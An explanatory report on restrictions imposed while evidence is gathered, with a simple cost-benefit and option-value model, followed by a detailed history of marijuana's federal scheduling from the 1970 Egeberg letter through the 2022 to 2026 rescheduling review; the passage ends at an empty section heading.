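# Restrictive holds on a technology while evidence is gathered: when they are imposed and whether they are revisited

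## What a restrictive hold pending evidence is

In August 1970 Roger Egeberg, a senior official at the US health department, recommended that Congress keep marijuana in Schedule I, the strictest of the five classes in its new drug law, "at least until the completion of certain studies now underway". He added that the Attorney General could move the drug later if the studies supported a different class. The reference site ProCon reproduces his letter.

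A restrictive hold pending evidence is a restriction that an authority imposes because evidence is incomplete, and that it promises, explicitly or implicitly, to review when more evidence arrives. Scientists have placed holds on gene-splicing experiments, governments have placed them on virus research and imported beef, and AI companies have placed them on their own models. These holds have lasted anywhere from months to decades.

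### The four elements

A hold in this sense has four elements:

- The authority chooses the strictest category available to it, where a milder one exists or could exist.
- Its reason is missing evidence. Nobody has shown that the thing is harmful, and nobody has shown that it is safe.
- Somebody is running studies that bear on the question, or the authority expects somebody to run them.
- The authority expects to review the restriction when the results come in.

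The choice of category can determine whether patients can get a drug. In the Controlled Substances Act of 1970, Schedule I is for drugs with a high potential for abuse and no accepted medical use. Doctors may prescribe Schedule II drugs, but Schedule I drugs are for research only, as the federal appeals judge Wright (1977) explained in *National Organization for the Reform of Marijuana Laws v. Drug Enforcement Administration*. The two schedules are otherwise similar. A chart in the appendix to his opinion gives both the same production quotas, vault storage and maximum prison terms for a first trafficking offence.

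The expectation that a hold will be reviewed can be weak, falling well short of a duty. In *Petition to decontrol marihuana*, a legal opinion for the Justice Department, Lawton (1972) found evidence that "at least some members of Congress" had thought the marijuana decision reviewable. A year later, in *United States of America v. John C. Kiffer et al* (1973), the Second Circuit observed that anyone with new information could ask for a different classification, "at least in theory".

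Most of the scholarly work on provisional restrictions concerns moratoria. In *Moratoria for Global Governance and Contested Technology*, Herzog and Parson (2016) define a moratorium as a temporary or provisional prohibition, which they place between consent and prohibition. They examine what activities each moratorium covers, who adopts it, who must obey it, and whether it ends after a fixed time, when an outside condition is met, or by a vote of the participants. The category of holds excludes moratoria that states adopt to ease a negotiation or mark a dispute of principle, but includes heavy conditions on an activity that remains legal.

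A hold's trigger is the fact or finding that leads an authority to impose it. Its release condition is what somebody must show or do before the authority lifts or loosens it. Its expiry date, if it has one, is when it lapses unless someone renews it. Egeberg's letter had no expiry date and an incomplete release condition, because he pointed to studies but didn't say what result would be good enough.

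### Bans, pre-market approval and the precautionary principle

A ban based on shown harm needs no further study. New evidence might eventually undo it, but nobody has promised to look for any. SRM360's *SRM Bans and Moratoria*, an explainer from an information site on solar geoengineering (reflecting sunlight to cool the planet), distinguishes the two by purpose. A ban is meant to stop an activity indefinitely because people consider it wrong or too risky, while a moratorium is meant to allow time for learning or bargaining.

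A moratorium amounts to a ban if the conditions for lifting it are so onerous or vague that nobody can meet them. An SRM360 explainer gives germ-line gene therapy (changes to human DNA that children inherit) as an example. It also classes a 2022 proposal for an international "non-use agreement" on solar geoengineering as a ban. The proposal's proponents wrote that the agreement's duration would stay open to political debate, but they described no way to lift it. The conditions for lifting a hold are therefore better evidence of what an authority has imposed than the label it uses.

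Pre-market approval also keeps a product off sale until data arrive, but it gives the company a way to end the restriction. A company that wants to ship a new drug across US state lines files a New Drug Application with the federal regulator. It runs and pays for the trials, and may sell the drug if the results satisfy the regulator. Under a hold, the party that wants release may have no such route. Wright pointed out that even if campaigners won approval of a New Drug Application for marijuana, they would still have to ask the drug enforcement agency separately to move the drug out of Schedule I. He also called placement in Schedule I a "self-fulfilling prophecy" for medical use. Schedule I limits a drug to research, so doctors in general cannot adopt it, and its lack of accepted medical use then counts as a reason to keep it in Schedule I.

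The precautionary principle is much broader than a hold. In the Rio Declaration of 1992, quoted by Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), the principle is that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to put off measures against serious or irreversible damage. This permits action before proof, and a government could cite it for a warning label as easily as for a permanent ban. It does not oblige a regulator to pick the strictest category, commission studies or return to the question. International trade law does attach duties of that sort to what it calls provisional measures, which are health restrictions imposed on insufficient evidence.

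### Burden of proof and the two errors

Studies are often inconclusive, and the side that loses when they are bears the burden of proof. Under a hold with no expiry date, that side is those who want release, because the restriction continues if the studies stall or finish without a clear answer. An expiry date shifts the burden to those who want to keep the restriction, because the hold lapses unless they can make a case for renewal.

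The side that bears the burden of proof need not be the side that produces the evidence. A government may promise to fund the studies while a manufacturer or a group of patients bears the loss if the studies never appear. This arrangement is awkward because the party best placed to produce the evidence loses little if it is delayed.

An authority deciding under uncertainty can make two errors: restricting something safe or permitting something dangerous. More caution makes the second error less common but the first more common, and only better evidence reduces both. Permitting something dangerous is also easier to recognize as a mistake. If a regulator lets a dangerous drug onto the market, doctors can count the injured patients, but if it keeps a safe drug off the market, most of the people who would have benefited don't know it, and there is no ordinary use to reveal the mistake.

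### When a hold is the better choice

A simple rule weighs the two errors against each other. Let *p* be the probability that the thing is dangerous, *H* the yearly harm if it is dangerous and permitted, and *B* the yearly benefit if it is safe and permitted. Permitting it has an expected cost of *pH* a year. Holding it has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*B*, the benefit that people forgo if it was safe all along. So a hold is right when

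*pH* > (1 − *p*)*B*

Collecting the terms in *p* gives *p*(*H* + *B*) > *B*. The break-even probability, at which restricting and permitting cost the same, is therefore

*B* / (*H* + *B*)

In an invented example, *H* = 100 and *B* = 5, so the break-even chance of danger is 5/105, or about 4.8%. The authority initially puts the chance of danger at 10%. The table shows what it should do at that estimate and how different studies would affect the decision.

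| Evidence so far | *p* | Yearly cost of permitting | Yearly cost of holding | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No study yet | 10% | 10.0 | 4.5 | Hold, by 5.5 |
| One strong reassuring study | 2% | 2.0 | 4.9 | Permit, by 2.9 |
| One weak reassuring study | 6.3% | 6.3 | 4.7 | Hold, by 1.6 |
| Two weak reassuring studies | 3.8% | 3.8 | 4.8 | Permit, by 1.0 |

At 10% the hold is clearly right. After the strong study it is clearly wrong, and every further year of it costs 2.9 units.

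A study's strength here is its chance of detecting a real danger. Suppose 100 of 1,000 cases like this one are dangerous, and a study never raises a false alarm. If it detects 82% of dangers, it clears 18 dangerous cases along with the 900 safe ones, so a clean result lowers *p* to 18 out of 918, or 2%. If it detects only 40%, it clears 60 dangerous cases, and *p* falls only to 6.3%. To reach break-even in this example, a study must detect 55% of dangers. If it detects fewer, the hold stays in place even after a clean result, however honest the regulator is.

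A regulator who promises to wait "until the studies are complete" and follows the rule will lift the hold only if the studies find no danger and were good enough to have found one. The promise sounds as if finding nothing would be enough, so people may suspect bad faith when the studies finish and the hold continues. They may be right, but weak studies would produce the same outcome. Weak studies can still be enough when combined, as in the last row of the table, which assumes two independent studies that each catch 40% of dangers.

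The answer also depends heavily on *H* and *B*, which people may dispute as much as *p*. If *H* is 1,000 instead of 100, break-even drops to about 0.5%, and a single study would have to catch more than 95% of dangers to end the hold. If *H* is 100 and *B* is 20, break-even rises to about 17%, and the hold is wrong from the start. Evidence of benefit can therefore end a hold without new evidence about danger.

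The rule is also crude because it assumes that a hold prevents all of the harm. Some drug users, for example, disobey drug laws. If the hold prevented only half the harm but still blocked all of the benefit, the break-even point in the original example would rise from 4.8% to about 9%.

### Irreversibility and the value of waiting

The calculation so far considers one year at a time and assumes that the authority can always reverse its decision the next year. That assumption fails, for example, once an organism has spread in the wild or a method has been published, because nobody can take either back.

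*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) is the standard economic treatment of such decisions. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) restates the model in its simplest form. An owner can preserve or develop a piece of land in each of two periods. Development is irreversible, its future benefits are uncertain, and the owner learns what they are at the start of the second period. An owner who preserves the land at first can then choose the better use. The expected value of choosing after learning is never lower than the value of choosing now based on averages, and it is higher whenever the new information could change the choice. In symbols, with *X* and *Y* as the uncertain future benefits of preserving and developing, E[max(*X*, *Y*)] ≥ max(E[*X*], E[*Y*]). Economists call the gain quasi-option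 value.

The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter of its guide to cost-benefit analysis, gives a numerical version about a forest. It compares an owner who commits to preserving the forest forever with one who leaves it standing for the first period and then decides. If the forest proves valuable, both keep it and get 320. If it proves nearly worthless, the owner who committed gets 60, while the one who waited can clear it in the second period and get 140.

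The same reasoning can justify a hold that would be too cautious under the simple rule. Suppose *H* is still 100 and *B* is still 5, but *p* is 3%, which is below break-even. Permitting is then worth 1.85 units a year on average (0.97 × 5 minus 0.03 × 100). Suppose also that the decision matters for ten years and a study will settle the question after one. If the authority can easily withdraw its permission, it should permit now and withdraw if the study finds harm. If it cannot withdraw, permitting now is worth 18.5 units over the ten years. Holding for a year, and then permitting only if the technology is safe, is worth 0.97 × 5 × 9, or about 43.7 units. The option to wait is worth roughly 25 units, so the authority should hold.

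The advantage shrinks if the study runs late. Each year of delay reduces the value of waiting by another 4.85 units, so in this example the hold is worthwhile if the results arrive within six years but not if they take seven. If no study is coming, waiting has no value from the outset, because the authority gives up 1.85 units in the first year and faces the same choice at the end of it. Fisher makes the same point about the general model, where postponing a decision is worth something only because the decision-maker learns by waiting, and without that "nothing would be gained".

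Waiting also has no such value if no plausible result would change the decision, or if the authority can withdraw permission before much harm is done. Delay may itself do irreversible damage. The OECD chapter discusses this for climate policy, where waiting for better science avoids spending money that could not be recovered but lets warming continue. A hold on a medicine presents the same difficulty if patients die in the meantime, since both holding and permitting it may cause irreversible losses.

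There is little evidence on how much quasi-option value matters in real cases. The OECD chapter cites a study of tropical forest in Costa Rica in which it favoured more conservation, but mattered considerably less than getting the ordinary estimates of costs and benefits right.

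## Marijuana in Schedule I, 1970 to 2016

Waiting for a study is worthwhile only if its result could change the decision. In August 1970, Roger Egeberg advised Congress to keep marijuana in Schedule I until certain studies were complete, and he expected their results to matter. The law Congress passed two months later made it unlikely that those results would affect marijuana's classification.

### The criteria and the Egeberg letter

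The Controlled Substances Act sorts drugs into five schedules. A drug must meet three criteria to belong in Schedule I, which Judge Silberman set out in the D.C. Circuit's *Alliance for Cannabis Therapeutics v. Drug Enforcement Administration* (1991):

- It has a high potential for abuse.
- It has no currently accepted medical use in treatment in the United States.
- It lacks accepted safety for use under medical supervision.

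Drugs in Schedules II to V have an accepted medical use. Schedule II drugs have a high potential for abuse, as Schedule I drugs do, and abusing them may lead to severe dependence. Drugs in Schedules III to V have less potential for abuse. A dangerous drug that doctors use can therefore be in a less restrictive schedule than a milder one that they don't. Congress put cocaine in Schedule II, and marijuana in Schedule I with heroin. The Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) makes scheduling decisions for the Attorney General. Chuck Rosenberg, then its head, conceded in 2015 that marijuana was probably not as dangerous as heroin.

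Some people had questioned whether the plant produced "severe psychological or physical dependence", and Egeberg wrote that there was "still a considerable void in our knowledge" of the plant and its active drug. He expected the studies to resolve the question, but he named none of them and gave no deadline for their results.

Egeberg treated severe dependence as a requirement of both Schedule I and Schedule II, but the Act as passed does not include it among the criteria for Schedule I. A study showing that marijuana caused no severe dependence would have answered his question, but release from Schedule I depended mainly on accepted medical use, which the drug would still have lacked. Donnie Marshall, a later head of the DEA, explained in the agency's *Notice of Denial of Petition* (2001) that Congress created only one schedule for drugs of abuse without an accepted medical use, so such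 a drug must stay in Schedule I even if its potential for abuse is fairly low.

### The commission of 1972

The same statute created the National Commission on Marihuana and Drug Abuse to study marijuana. Its chairman, Raymond Shafer, sent its report, *A Signal of Misunderstanding*, to the President and Congress in March 1972. Gardner argues in *The Shafer Commission Report 1972*, an article from the cannabis press, that members of Congress who thought marijuana relatively safe had used the commission to put off the scheduling decision.

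The commission found little evidence that occasional use caused physical or psychological harm. It recommended that private possession for personal use should no longer be a crime, but it did not want the government to be indifferent. In what appears to be its policy chapter, found in the Alaska Legislature's committee files, it weighed discouraging marijuana use against staying neutral. It wrote that several considerations favoured discouragement "at the present time", though none was conclusive by itself. One was that Americans had long wanted alcohol and tobacco, whereas their preference for marijuana was still ambiguous.

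In the same years, the health department also sent Congress a series of reports on marijuana and health, and the U.S. Senate reprinted a summary of the fourth in the record of a 1974 hearing. The record also includes a 1973 *Medical Tribune* article about a study of chronic users that, according to the headline, found no chromosome breaks or brain damage. One newspaper article is weak evidence, but even strong evidence that marijuana did not cause these harms could not have shown that doctors accepted it as a medicine.

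Nobody had a duty to act on these results. The commission's main proposal concerned criminal penalties, which Congress could change without changing marijuana's schedule, and President Nixon rejected it. The Attorney General could reschedule marijuana but did not have to respond to the commission, so in practice someone outside the government had to request rescheduling.

### The first petition and the treaty

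In May 1972, the National Organization for the Reform of Marijuana Laws (NORML), a campaign group, petitioned the DEA's predecessor, the Bureau of Narcotics and Dangerous Drugs, to remove marijuana from control or move it to Schedule V. Normally the health department would have evaluated the medical evidence, and its scientific findings would have bound the Attorney General. But the bureau cited a treaty and refused to accept the petition, so the health department never reviewed it.

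The Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs of 1961 obliges its members to control cannabis through measures including licences and quotas. The Controlled Substances Act allows the Attorney General to schedule a drug as a treaty requires without the usual medical findings. A White House drug office argued that this power covered only drugs newly added to the treaty's lists. Lawton disagreed, reasoning that if the power didn't also cover petitions to loosen control, the health department could recommend no control at all and the Attorney General would have to comply, in breach of the treaty.

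This was a good argument against Schedule V, which has no production quotas, but not for Schedule I. Lawton concluded that either Schedule I or Schedule II would satisfy the treaty, since the quotas apply to both and the treaty permits medical use. In 1977 the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, took a similar view. According to a summary by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which licenses medicines, the court considered Schedule II strict enough for the plant and its resin, and Schedule V strict enough for the separated leaves and the seeds (Federal Register, 1982). The treaty also listed cannabis as a particularly dangerous drug, but it let each country decide whether to impose extra controls on drugs in that category. The treaty therefore prevented the United States from simply decontrolling marijuana, but it didn't require the country to stop doctors from prescribing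 it.

The court sent the petition back three times, in 1974, 1977 and 1980. The first time, it ordered the DEA to hold hearings, after which the DEA again refused the petition. The second time, it ordered the agency to get the health department's evaluation, which NORML had requested five years earlier. An FDA advisory committee then recommended leaving the plant in Schedule I. It also recommended moving THC, the plant's main psychoactive ingredient, and the related compound cannabidiol to Schedule II, which would make research on them easier.

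The health secretary rejected the second recommendation in June 1979, saying that making research easier was not one of the Act's criteria. He was probably right about the law, but this meant the government could not loosen a hold to get the evidence needed to decide whether to lift it. The DEA denied the petition later that month without a hearing, and in October 1980 the court sent it back with instructions to consider new evidence of medical use.

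In 1982 the FDA again proposed leaving the marijuana plant in Schedule I. One of its reasons for finding a high potential for abuse was that people took marijuana on their own initiative rather than on medical advice. This reasoning was partly circular because doctors could legally supply the drug only for research, so nearly every user was bound to fit that description.

### Judge Young's recommendation and its rejection

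Francis Young, the DEA's administrative law judge, heard the case in 1987 and 1988. By then the dispute had narrowed to who had to accept a medical use before it counted as "accepted". Young thought that a significant minority of doctors was enough. He found that such a minority accepted marijuana for treating nausea from chemotherapy and muscle spasms from multiple sclerosis, but not for glaucoma. He thought the DEA was wrongly asking whether doctors should have accepted marijuana instead of whether they had.

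Young found no documented death from marijuana and called it one of the safest therapeutically active substances known. He accepted that people abused it and that it could do harm, but said the same was true of dozens of drugs in Schedule II. In September 1988 he recommended moving marijuana to that schedule.

John Lawn, the head of the DEA, rejected the recommendation in December 1989 and called Young's standard "preposterous". The newsletter *Brain/Mind Bulletin* reported the decision in *Medical pleas for marijuana rescheduling rejected* in February 1990. Young had cited a New Mexico programme in which more than 90% of cancer patients said that marijuana relieved side effects of chemotherapy, but Lawn wanted clinical trials. He assessed marijuana against eight characteristics of an accepted medicine, including established chemistry, human trials and use by a substantial share of doctors.

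The D.C. Circuit accepted most of this in 1991. The Act doesn't define "currently accepted medical use", so the judges said they would defer to the DEA's reading if it was reasonable, and they thought it reasonable to demand scientific evidence. Silberman added that the DEA's position might be weaker if virtually all doctors vigorously supported medical marijuana, but Young had found support among only a minority.

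The judges objected to three of the eight characteristics: the drug's general availability, recognition in standard medical references, and use by many doctors. Schedule I exists partly to stop doctors from obtaining drugs easily, so the judges could not see how any Schedule I drug could be in general use. Judge Wright had pointed out the same circularity in 1977. The court sent the case back for an explanation.

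### The five-part test

Robert Bonner, the next head of the DEA, replied in March 1992 with a new test, in the DEA's *Marijuana Scheduling Petition; Denial of Petition; Remand*. A drug has a currently accepted medical use only if it meets all five requirements. Bonner found that marijuana failed every one:

1. **Known and reproducible chemistry.** Manufacturers must be able to make standard doses. The plant contains more than 400 chemicals, and its THC content varied from less than 0.2% to more than 10%. Nobody knew how burning affected the mixture.
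2. **Adequate safety studies.** Most long-term animal studies had used THC, given by mouth or injection, rather than marijuana. Human studies were few and small, and nobody had done population studies like those on tobacco.
3. **Adequate and well-controlled studies of efficacy.** At least two valid studies must support each other. Bonner found none that proved marijuana effective for anything.
4. **Acceptance by qualified experts.** Either the FDA must approve the drug or there must be a national consensus among experts trained to evaluate drugs. A serious disagreement among them rules out a consensus.
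5. **Widely available evidence.** Unless the FDA has approved the drug, enough information must be published or otherwise available for experts to judge it. Bonner said that marijuana's failure on the first three points settled this one too.

He also listed evidence he would not consider, including isolated case reports, doctors' clinical impressions, studies of a related substance, and studies of marijuana combined with another drug. These exclusions removed most of NORML's case. Five of the glaucoma studies had tested pure THC. One cancer study had tested THC and marijuana together. Several states had given marijuana to patients in the 1970s and 1980s, but the patients took their regular medicines at the same time and nobody measured the results properly. Three studies found that marijuana lowered pressure in the eye, but they used very heavy doses for short periods and did not show that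 it preserved anyone's sight.

These are sensible rules for deciding whether a medicine works. Patients often feel better because they expect to, and a patient who takes two drugs can't tell which one helped. NORML's witnesses were also weak on the science. One cancer doctor swore that there was "voluminous" research on marijuana and nausea, then admitted under cross-examination that he doubted there were more than a few studies.

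The same rules are very demanding as conditions for ending a hold. Egeberg gave the lack of knowledge as a reason to wait in 1970, but by 1992 it had become a reason to conclude that marijuana had no accepted medical use, and therefore to keep it in Schedule I. Too few safety studies, no controlled trials or a dispute among experts would each have been enough for that conclusion.

Bonner's exclusions also kept independent weak studies from adding up to stronger evidence. Under the five-part test, even a hundred uncontrolled studies counted for nothing. Bonner was less strict about evidence of harm. In the same order that found the safety research inadequate, he wrote that marijuana damaged brain cells and was probably more likely than tobacco to cause cancer.

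Bonner removed the impossible conditions. In the D.C. Circuit's *Alliance for Cannabis Therapeutics v. Drug Enforcement Administration* (1994), the campaigners conceded that a Schedule I drug could in principle pass the new test. They also accused Bonner of bias, citing his remark that it was "a cruel hoax to offer false hope to desperately ill people". The judges rejected the accusation, found his preference for rigorous scientific proof over anecdotes reasonable, and upheld his order almost 22 years after NORML filed its petition. The five-part test governed every decision up to 2016. The health department later assessed marijuana with a separate two-part test, according to a Department of Justice opinion.

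### The refusals of 2001, 2011 and 2016

The DEA refused four more petitions before the end of 2016.

| Petitioner | Filed | Refused | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jon Gettman, a campaigner | July 1995 | March 2001 | 5 years 8 months |
| A coalition of cannabis groups | October 2002 | Mid-2011 | Almost 9 years |
| Bryan Krumm, a nurse practitioner | December 2009 | August 2016 | 6 years 8 months |
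| The governors of Rhode Island and Washington | November 2011 | August 2016 | 4 years 9 months |

Gettman tried to avoid the medical question by arguing that marijuana's potential for abuse was too low for Schedule I or II. He said that many people used the drug but few abused it. The health department replied that dependence and toxicity were not the only measures of abuse, and that how many people used a drug, and how often, also mattered. In a 1999 survey, 11.2 million of the 14.8 million Americans who used illegal drugs each month used marijuana. The DEA pointed out that winning this argument would not have been enough, because Gettman didn't claim that marijuana had an accepted medical use.

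In his case, the DEA took more than two years to send the petition to the health department, which took another three to reply. The DEA refused the petition within about two months of that reply.

The coalition argued that marijuana had medical uses. The DEA denied its petition in 2011, and the D.C. Circuit upheld the denial in 2013. According to Midpage's *Americans for Safe Access v. DEA*, a summary on a legal research site, the coalition's side relied on peer-reviewed studies. The court allowed the DEA to require well-controlled trials of the quality the FDA expects for a new drug. As in 1994, it did not require proof that marijuana was dangerous.

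The chemistry requirement was also no closer to being met. In 1982 the FDA had counted 421 known chemicals in the plant. Pharmacy Times' *DEA Denial of Petition to Reschedule Marijuana* describes a later review in which the health department counted 483 and complained that nobody had fully analysed them. Each newly identified compound added to the analysis required.

The two refusals in 2016 followed the same pattern. Krumm challenged the five-part test in court, and the D.C. Circuit (2018) rejected his case in a short order that cited its 2013 decision.

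### Did Schedule I block the research?

Supporters of rescheduling often say that marijuana could not leave Schedule I without research that Schedule I prevented. This is partly true, because a doctor who wants to give patients a Schedule I drug has to submit a research protocol to the FDA, register separately with the DEA, and follow special rules on storage and records. In 1991, the D.C. Circuit described these requirements as barriers to widespread use.

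Limited supply also made research difficult. Until 2021 only the University of Mississippi had a federal licence to grow marijuana for researchers, which it did under contract to the National Institute on Drug Abuse. Researchers who wanted a different product had no other legal source in the country. In November 2022, 52 years after Egeberg's letter, Congress passed the Medical Marijuana and Cannabidiol Research Expansion Act, which simplified registration for researchers and growers.

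But the rules did not stop all research. In 1982 the FDA reported that American researchers were investigating marijuana for nausea, glaucoma and muscle spasms, the three uses that NORML would argue for before Young. The state programmes reached many patients. If the states had randomly assigned patients to marijuana or a comparison treatment and recorded the results, the programmes might have produced the evidence that the DEA later said was missing.

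In 1980, researchers received only about 5 to 10% of the legal stock of marijuana, and the rest stayed in secure storage, according to the FDA's notice in the Federal Register. This suggests that the amount the single supplier grew was not the main constraint on research that year. Permission may still have been hard to get, since slow approvals would also have left marijuana in storage.

The best evidence that trials could end a hold comes from medicines based on chemicals found in marijuana. The makers of Marinol and Epidiolex ran controlled trials and won FDA approval, and the DEA then rescheduled the products. Marinol, a capsule of synthetic THC, was approved in 1985 and moved to Schedule II in 1986 and Schedule III in 1999. The DEA put Epidiolex, an epilepsy medicine made from cannabidiol extracted from the plant, in Schedule V in 2018.

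Doing this for the plant itself would have been much harder, because marijuana varies from plant to plant, while a capsule has a fixed dose. A company also profits from selling the capsule, but anybody with seeds can grow marijuana, so a company that paid for trials of it could expect its competitors to share the benefit. The trials of THC didn't help, because Bonner's rules excluded studies of any substance other than the one under review. Even two excellent trials of marijuana would not have met the chemistry requirement unless the researchers had also found a way to standardize the plant.

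Schedule I therefore made the research slower and more expensive, but not impossible. A bigger problem was probably that nobody was responsible for doing it. Egeberg had assumed that studies already under way would settle the matter. In 1992 Bonner told people who believed in medical marijuana to sponsor scientific research instead of spending their money on lobbying and "perennial litigation".

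## The marijuana review of 2022 to 2026

On 6 October 2022, President Joe Biden asked the health secretary and the Attorney General to review marijuana's schedule. He said it made no sense for the law to treat marijuana like heroin and more strictly than fentanyl, and he didn't cite a new study. The same day, he pardoned people convicted of simple possession under federal law.

The health department answered the President's request in under eleven months, after taking about three years to evaluate Jon Gettman's petition in the 1990s. On 29 August 2023 it recommended placing marijuana in Schedule III. In its previous review, it had recommended Schedule I.

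### The two-part test

Marijuana had failed the DEA's five-part test of accepted medical use in every review since 1992, so the department wrote a different test:

1. Licensed practitioners must have widespread, current experience with the drug's medical use, under state programmes and with the recognition of the bodies that regulate medicine.
2. Some credible scientific evidence must support at least one of the uses that pass the first part.

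For the first part, the department counted more than 30,000 practitioners authorized to recommend marijuana and more than six million registered patients across 43 US jurisdictions. For the second, the FDA reviewed the research on seven conditions and found credible support for using marijuana to treat three: pain, loss of appetite from illness, and nausea and vomiting, such as from chemotherapy. The department did not claim that this evidence would be enough for the FDA to approve marijuana as a medicine.

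The new test is much easier to pass because it drops Robert Bonner's requirements for two valid efficacy studies and reproducible chemistry. Its first part is close to the standard Judge Young proposed in 1988.

It also avoids the circularity that had troubled judges since 1977, but only because the states had stopped following federal policy. California authorized medical marijuana in 1996, and forty states now permit it. Doctors in those states gained the experience that Schedule I is supposed to prevent. Marijuana could not have passed the first part if every state had respected the hold, and a Schedule I drug without state programmes still cannot pass it.

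### The evidence on abuse and dependence

The department also had to show that marijuana had less potential for abuse than drugs in Schedules I and II. DEA's *Schedules of Controlled Substances* (2026), the final rule that moved some marijuana to Schedule III, summarizes this part of the evaluation.

The department compared marijuana with drugs including heroin, cocaine, oxycodone, fentanyl, ketamine and the benzodiazepines. Marijuana ranked among the lowest for overdose deaths, for hospital and emergency visits adjusted for the number of users, and for users' risk of developing a serious substance abuse disorder. Heroin, cocaine and oxycodone usually ranked near the top. The comparison is more reassuring because the figures included people who used products with very high levels of THC.

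The department acknowledged weaknesses in the comparison. Different kinds of people use each drug, and the rankings changed from one database to another. The rankings often did not match the drugs' existing schedules, so a low rank could not by itself identify the right schedule. The department relied on its judgement of the evidence as a whole.

The department also weighed the extent of marijuana use differently. In Gettman's case, it had treated the large number of users as a sign of high potential for abuse. Marijuana was still the most widely used illegal drug in the 2022 national survey, and 30% of its non-medical users took it on 20 or more days a month, but the department now gave more weight to how rarely marijuana use led to serious outcomes.

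The review found that withdrawal symptoms such as poor sleep and irritability peaked within two to six days and faded over one to two weeks. They were about as bad as those from tobacco and milder than those from alcohol. It concluded that marijuana could cause low or moderate physical dependence, and that most users did not develop high psychological dependence. This was a fairly direct answer to Roger Egeberg's 1970 question about severe dependence.

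Kreit (2026), in a law review article, argues that these findings could help campaigners press for an even less restrictive schedule than III.

### New studies or a new standard?

The new standard made the larger difference. If marijuana had passed the five-part test, the Department of Health and Human Services would not have needed the two-part test, and the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel would not have had to decide whether a drug that failed the old test could still have an accepted medical use. In April 2024, the office decided that it could, finding the five-part test too narrow and the two-part test sufficient.

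But marijuana would probably not have met the new standard in 1992. No state then had a medical programme on the scale of those that the department counted in 2023, so marijuana would have had difficulty meeting the first part. The main change between the two reviews was the increase in medical use, and Bonner's rules gave no weight to doctors' impressions of how their patients fared. New research contributed more to the findings on abuse, where the department had better data on outcomes.

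### The stalled hearing and the executive order

In May 2024 the Justice Department formally proposed moving marijuana to Schedule III. Opponents were entitled to a hearing, and the DEA planned to begin taking testimony in January 2025. Days before then, the agency's judge cancelled the hearing so that supporters of rescheduling could appeal over claims that the DEA was secretly working against the proposal it was supposed to defend. The hearing never resumed.

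On 18 December 2025, with health secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. beside him, President Donald Trump signed an executive order telling the Attorney General to finish rescheduling marijuana. MMJ International Holdings' *Kennedy's Own Words Raise Questions About DOJ's Marijuana Rescheduling Order* (2026), a press release from a company that opposes the change, quotes the official transcript of Kennedy's remarks. Kennedy called the evidence "anecdotal" and "hypothetical" because researchers had been unable to do scientific studies, which he said rescheduling would finally allow.

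Kennedy was speaking off the cuff, and his department had made a stronger case in 2023. Still, he reversed the reasoning of his predecessor in 1979, who had refused to loosen controls on THC just to help research. Kennedy wanted a decision so that the studies could happen, whereas Egeberg had wanted the studies done first.

### The final rule of April 2026

On 28 April 2026, the government published a final rule, effective immediately, that moved two categories to Schedule III: FDA-approved medicines that contain marijuana, and marijuana covered by a state medical licence. The first category probably contained few or no products, since the DEA had already rescheduled Marinol and Epidiolex, but the second covered an existing industry.

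The acting Attorney General, Todd Blanche, used a treaty power instead of the ordinary procedure. This power requires neither medical findings nor a hearing, and the government had cited it in 1972 when it refused NORML's petition. The DEA's rule relies on Lawton's 1972 opinion.

The D.C. Circuit said in 1977 that the health department must be consulted when more than one schedule would satisfy the treaty. The rule's response is that the department had already given its evaluation in 2023. Blanche wrote that he didn't have to consider that evaluation, but had chosen the option closest to its findings.

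So the government didn't need the two-part test to release this marijuana. It reached the result the department had recommended, but used a power that would have let it act without the department's evidence.

### The hearing on the remaining marijuana

The Justice Department also ended the stalled proceedings and promised a new hearing on rescheduling marijuana as a whole, with firm deadlines and a start date of 29 June (Justice Department, 2026). Derek Julius, the DEA's chief administrative law judge, heard 11 days of testimony, ending on 15 July. The transcript runs to 2,533 pages (MJBizDaily, *Marijuana rescheduling decision nears as DEA publishes hearing transcript*, 2026).

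The DEA admitted seven outside parties, all of whom opposed the change. High Times' *DEA Judge Freezes Cannabis Rescheduling Over a Report About Missing Paperwork* reports that the agency told at least some supporters they had no right to take part because the proposal would not harm them. This left the change's main advocate as the DEA, which had refused every petition to reschedule marijuana up to 2016.

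The government's own staff did not always help its case. *Marijuana Rescheduling* (Hasse, 2026) notes that the government's 50-page closing brief mentions the DEA's own pharmacologist once, while the opponents' brief cites her 25 times.

### Did the government change the test in mid-review?

The opponents' most serious objection is that the department changed the standard after it had begun the evaluation. MMJ International Holdings' *DEA Marijuana Rescheduling Hearing Closes With Government Not Meeting Its Burden* (2026) says that people outside the FDA's scientific staff imposed the two-part test in July 2023, after about ten months of work under the traditional standard. It also says that Dominic Chiapperino, who directs the FDA's Controlled Substance Staff, admitted in his hearing testimony that the agency never completed a five-part analysis and that marijuana "would not have passed"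 one.

MMJ has a commercial interest in the stricter test because it is developing its own cannabinoid medicines through FDA trials, which sellers of state-licensed marijuana can avoid. Its press release also covers only selected parts of a very long transcript. But the testimony it describes is plausible, because a department that expected marijuana to pass the old test would have had little reason to replace that test. If the July date is right, the recommendation came less than two months after the new test.

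In its closing brief of August 2026, DEA (2026) argued that marijuana had at least one accepted medical use, for nausea and vomiting from chemotherapy, and therefore could "no longer remain" in Schedule I. It also said that it owed significant deference to the health department's assessment. Julius had asked for separate arguments on whether the Office of Legal Counsel's opinion, which approved the two-part test, was binding. If the opinion is binding, he may have little room to prefer the old test.

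If introducing a new test in mid-case were always unlawful, the five-part test that opponents want to restore would have been unlawful too. Neither test is in the Act, and Bonner introduced the five-part test in 1992, more than three years after Young had finished hearing the case. The D.C. Circuit upheld the result.

Even so, a standard written after months of review may have been chosen because it gives the desired answer, even if it is a better reading of the law. Writing the standard before anyone has assessed the evidence makes this harder. The department could have reduced the suspicion by publishing the two-part test for comment before using it, or by reporting the results under both tests.

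A court may eventually have to choose between the definitions of "currently accepted medical use." In 1991 the D.C. Circuit deferred to the DEA's reading, as judges then did when a law was unclear. The Supreme Court ended that practice in 2024, so judges reviewing a rule on the remaining marijuana would have to decide for themselves what the phrase means. Kreit argues that neglected evidence from the history of the drug laws undermines the DEA's traditional definition.

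### The auditors' report and the stay

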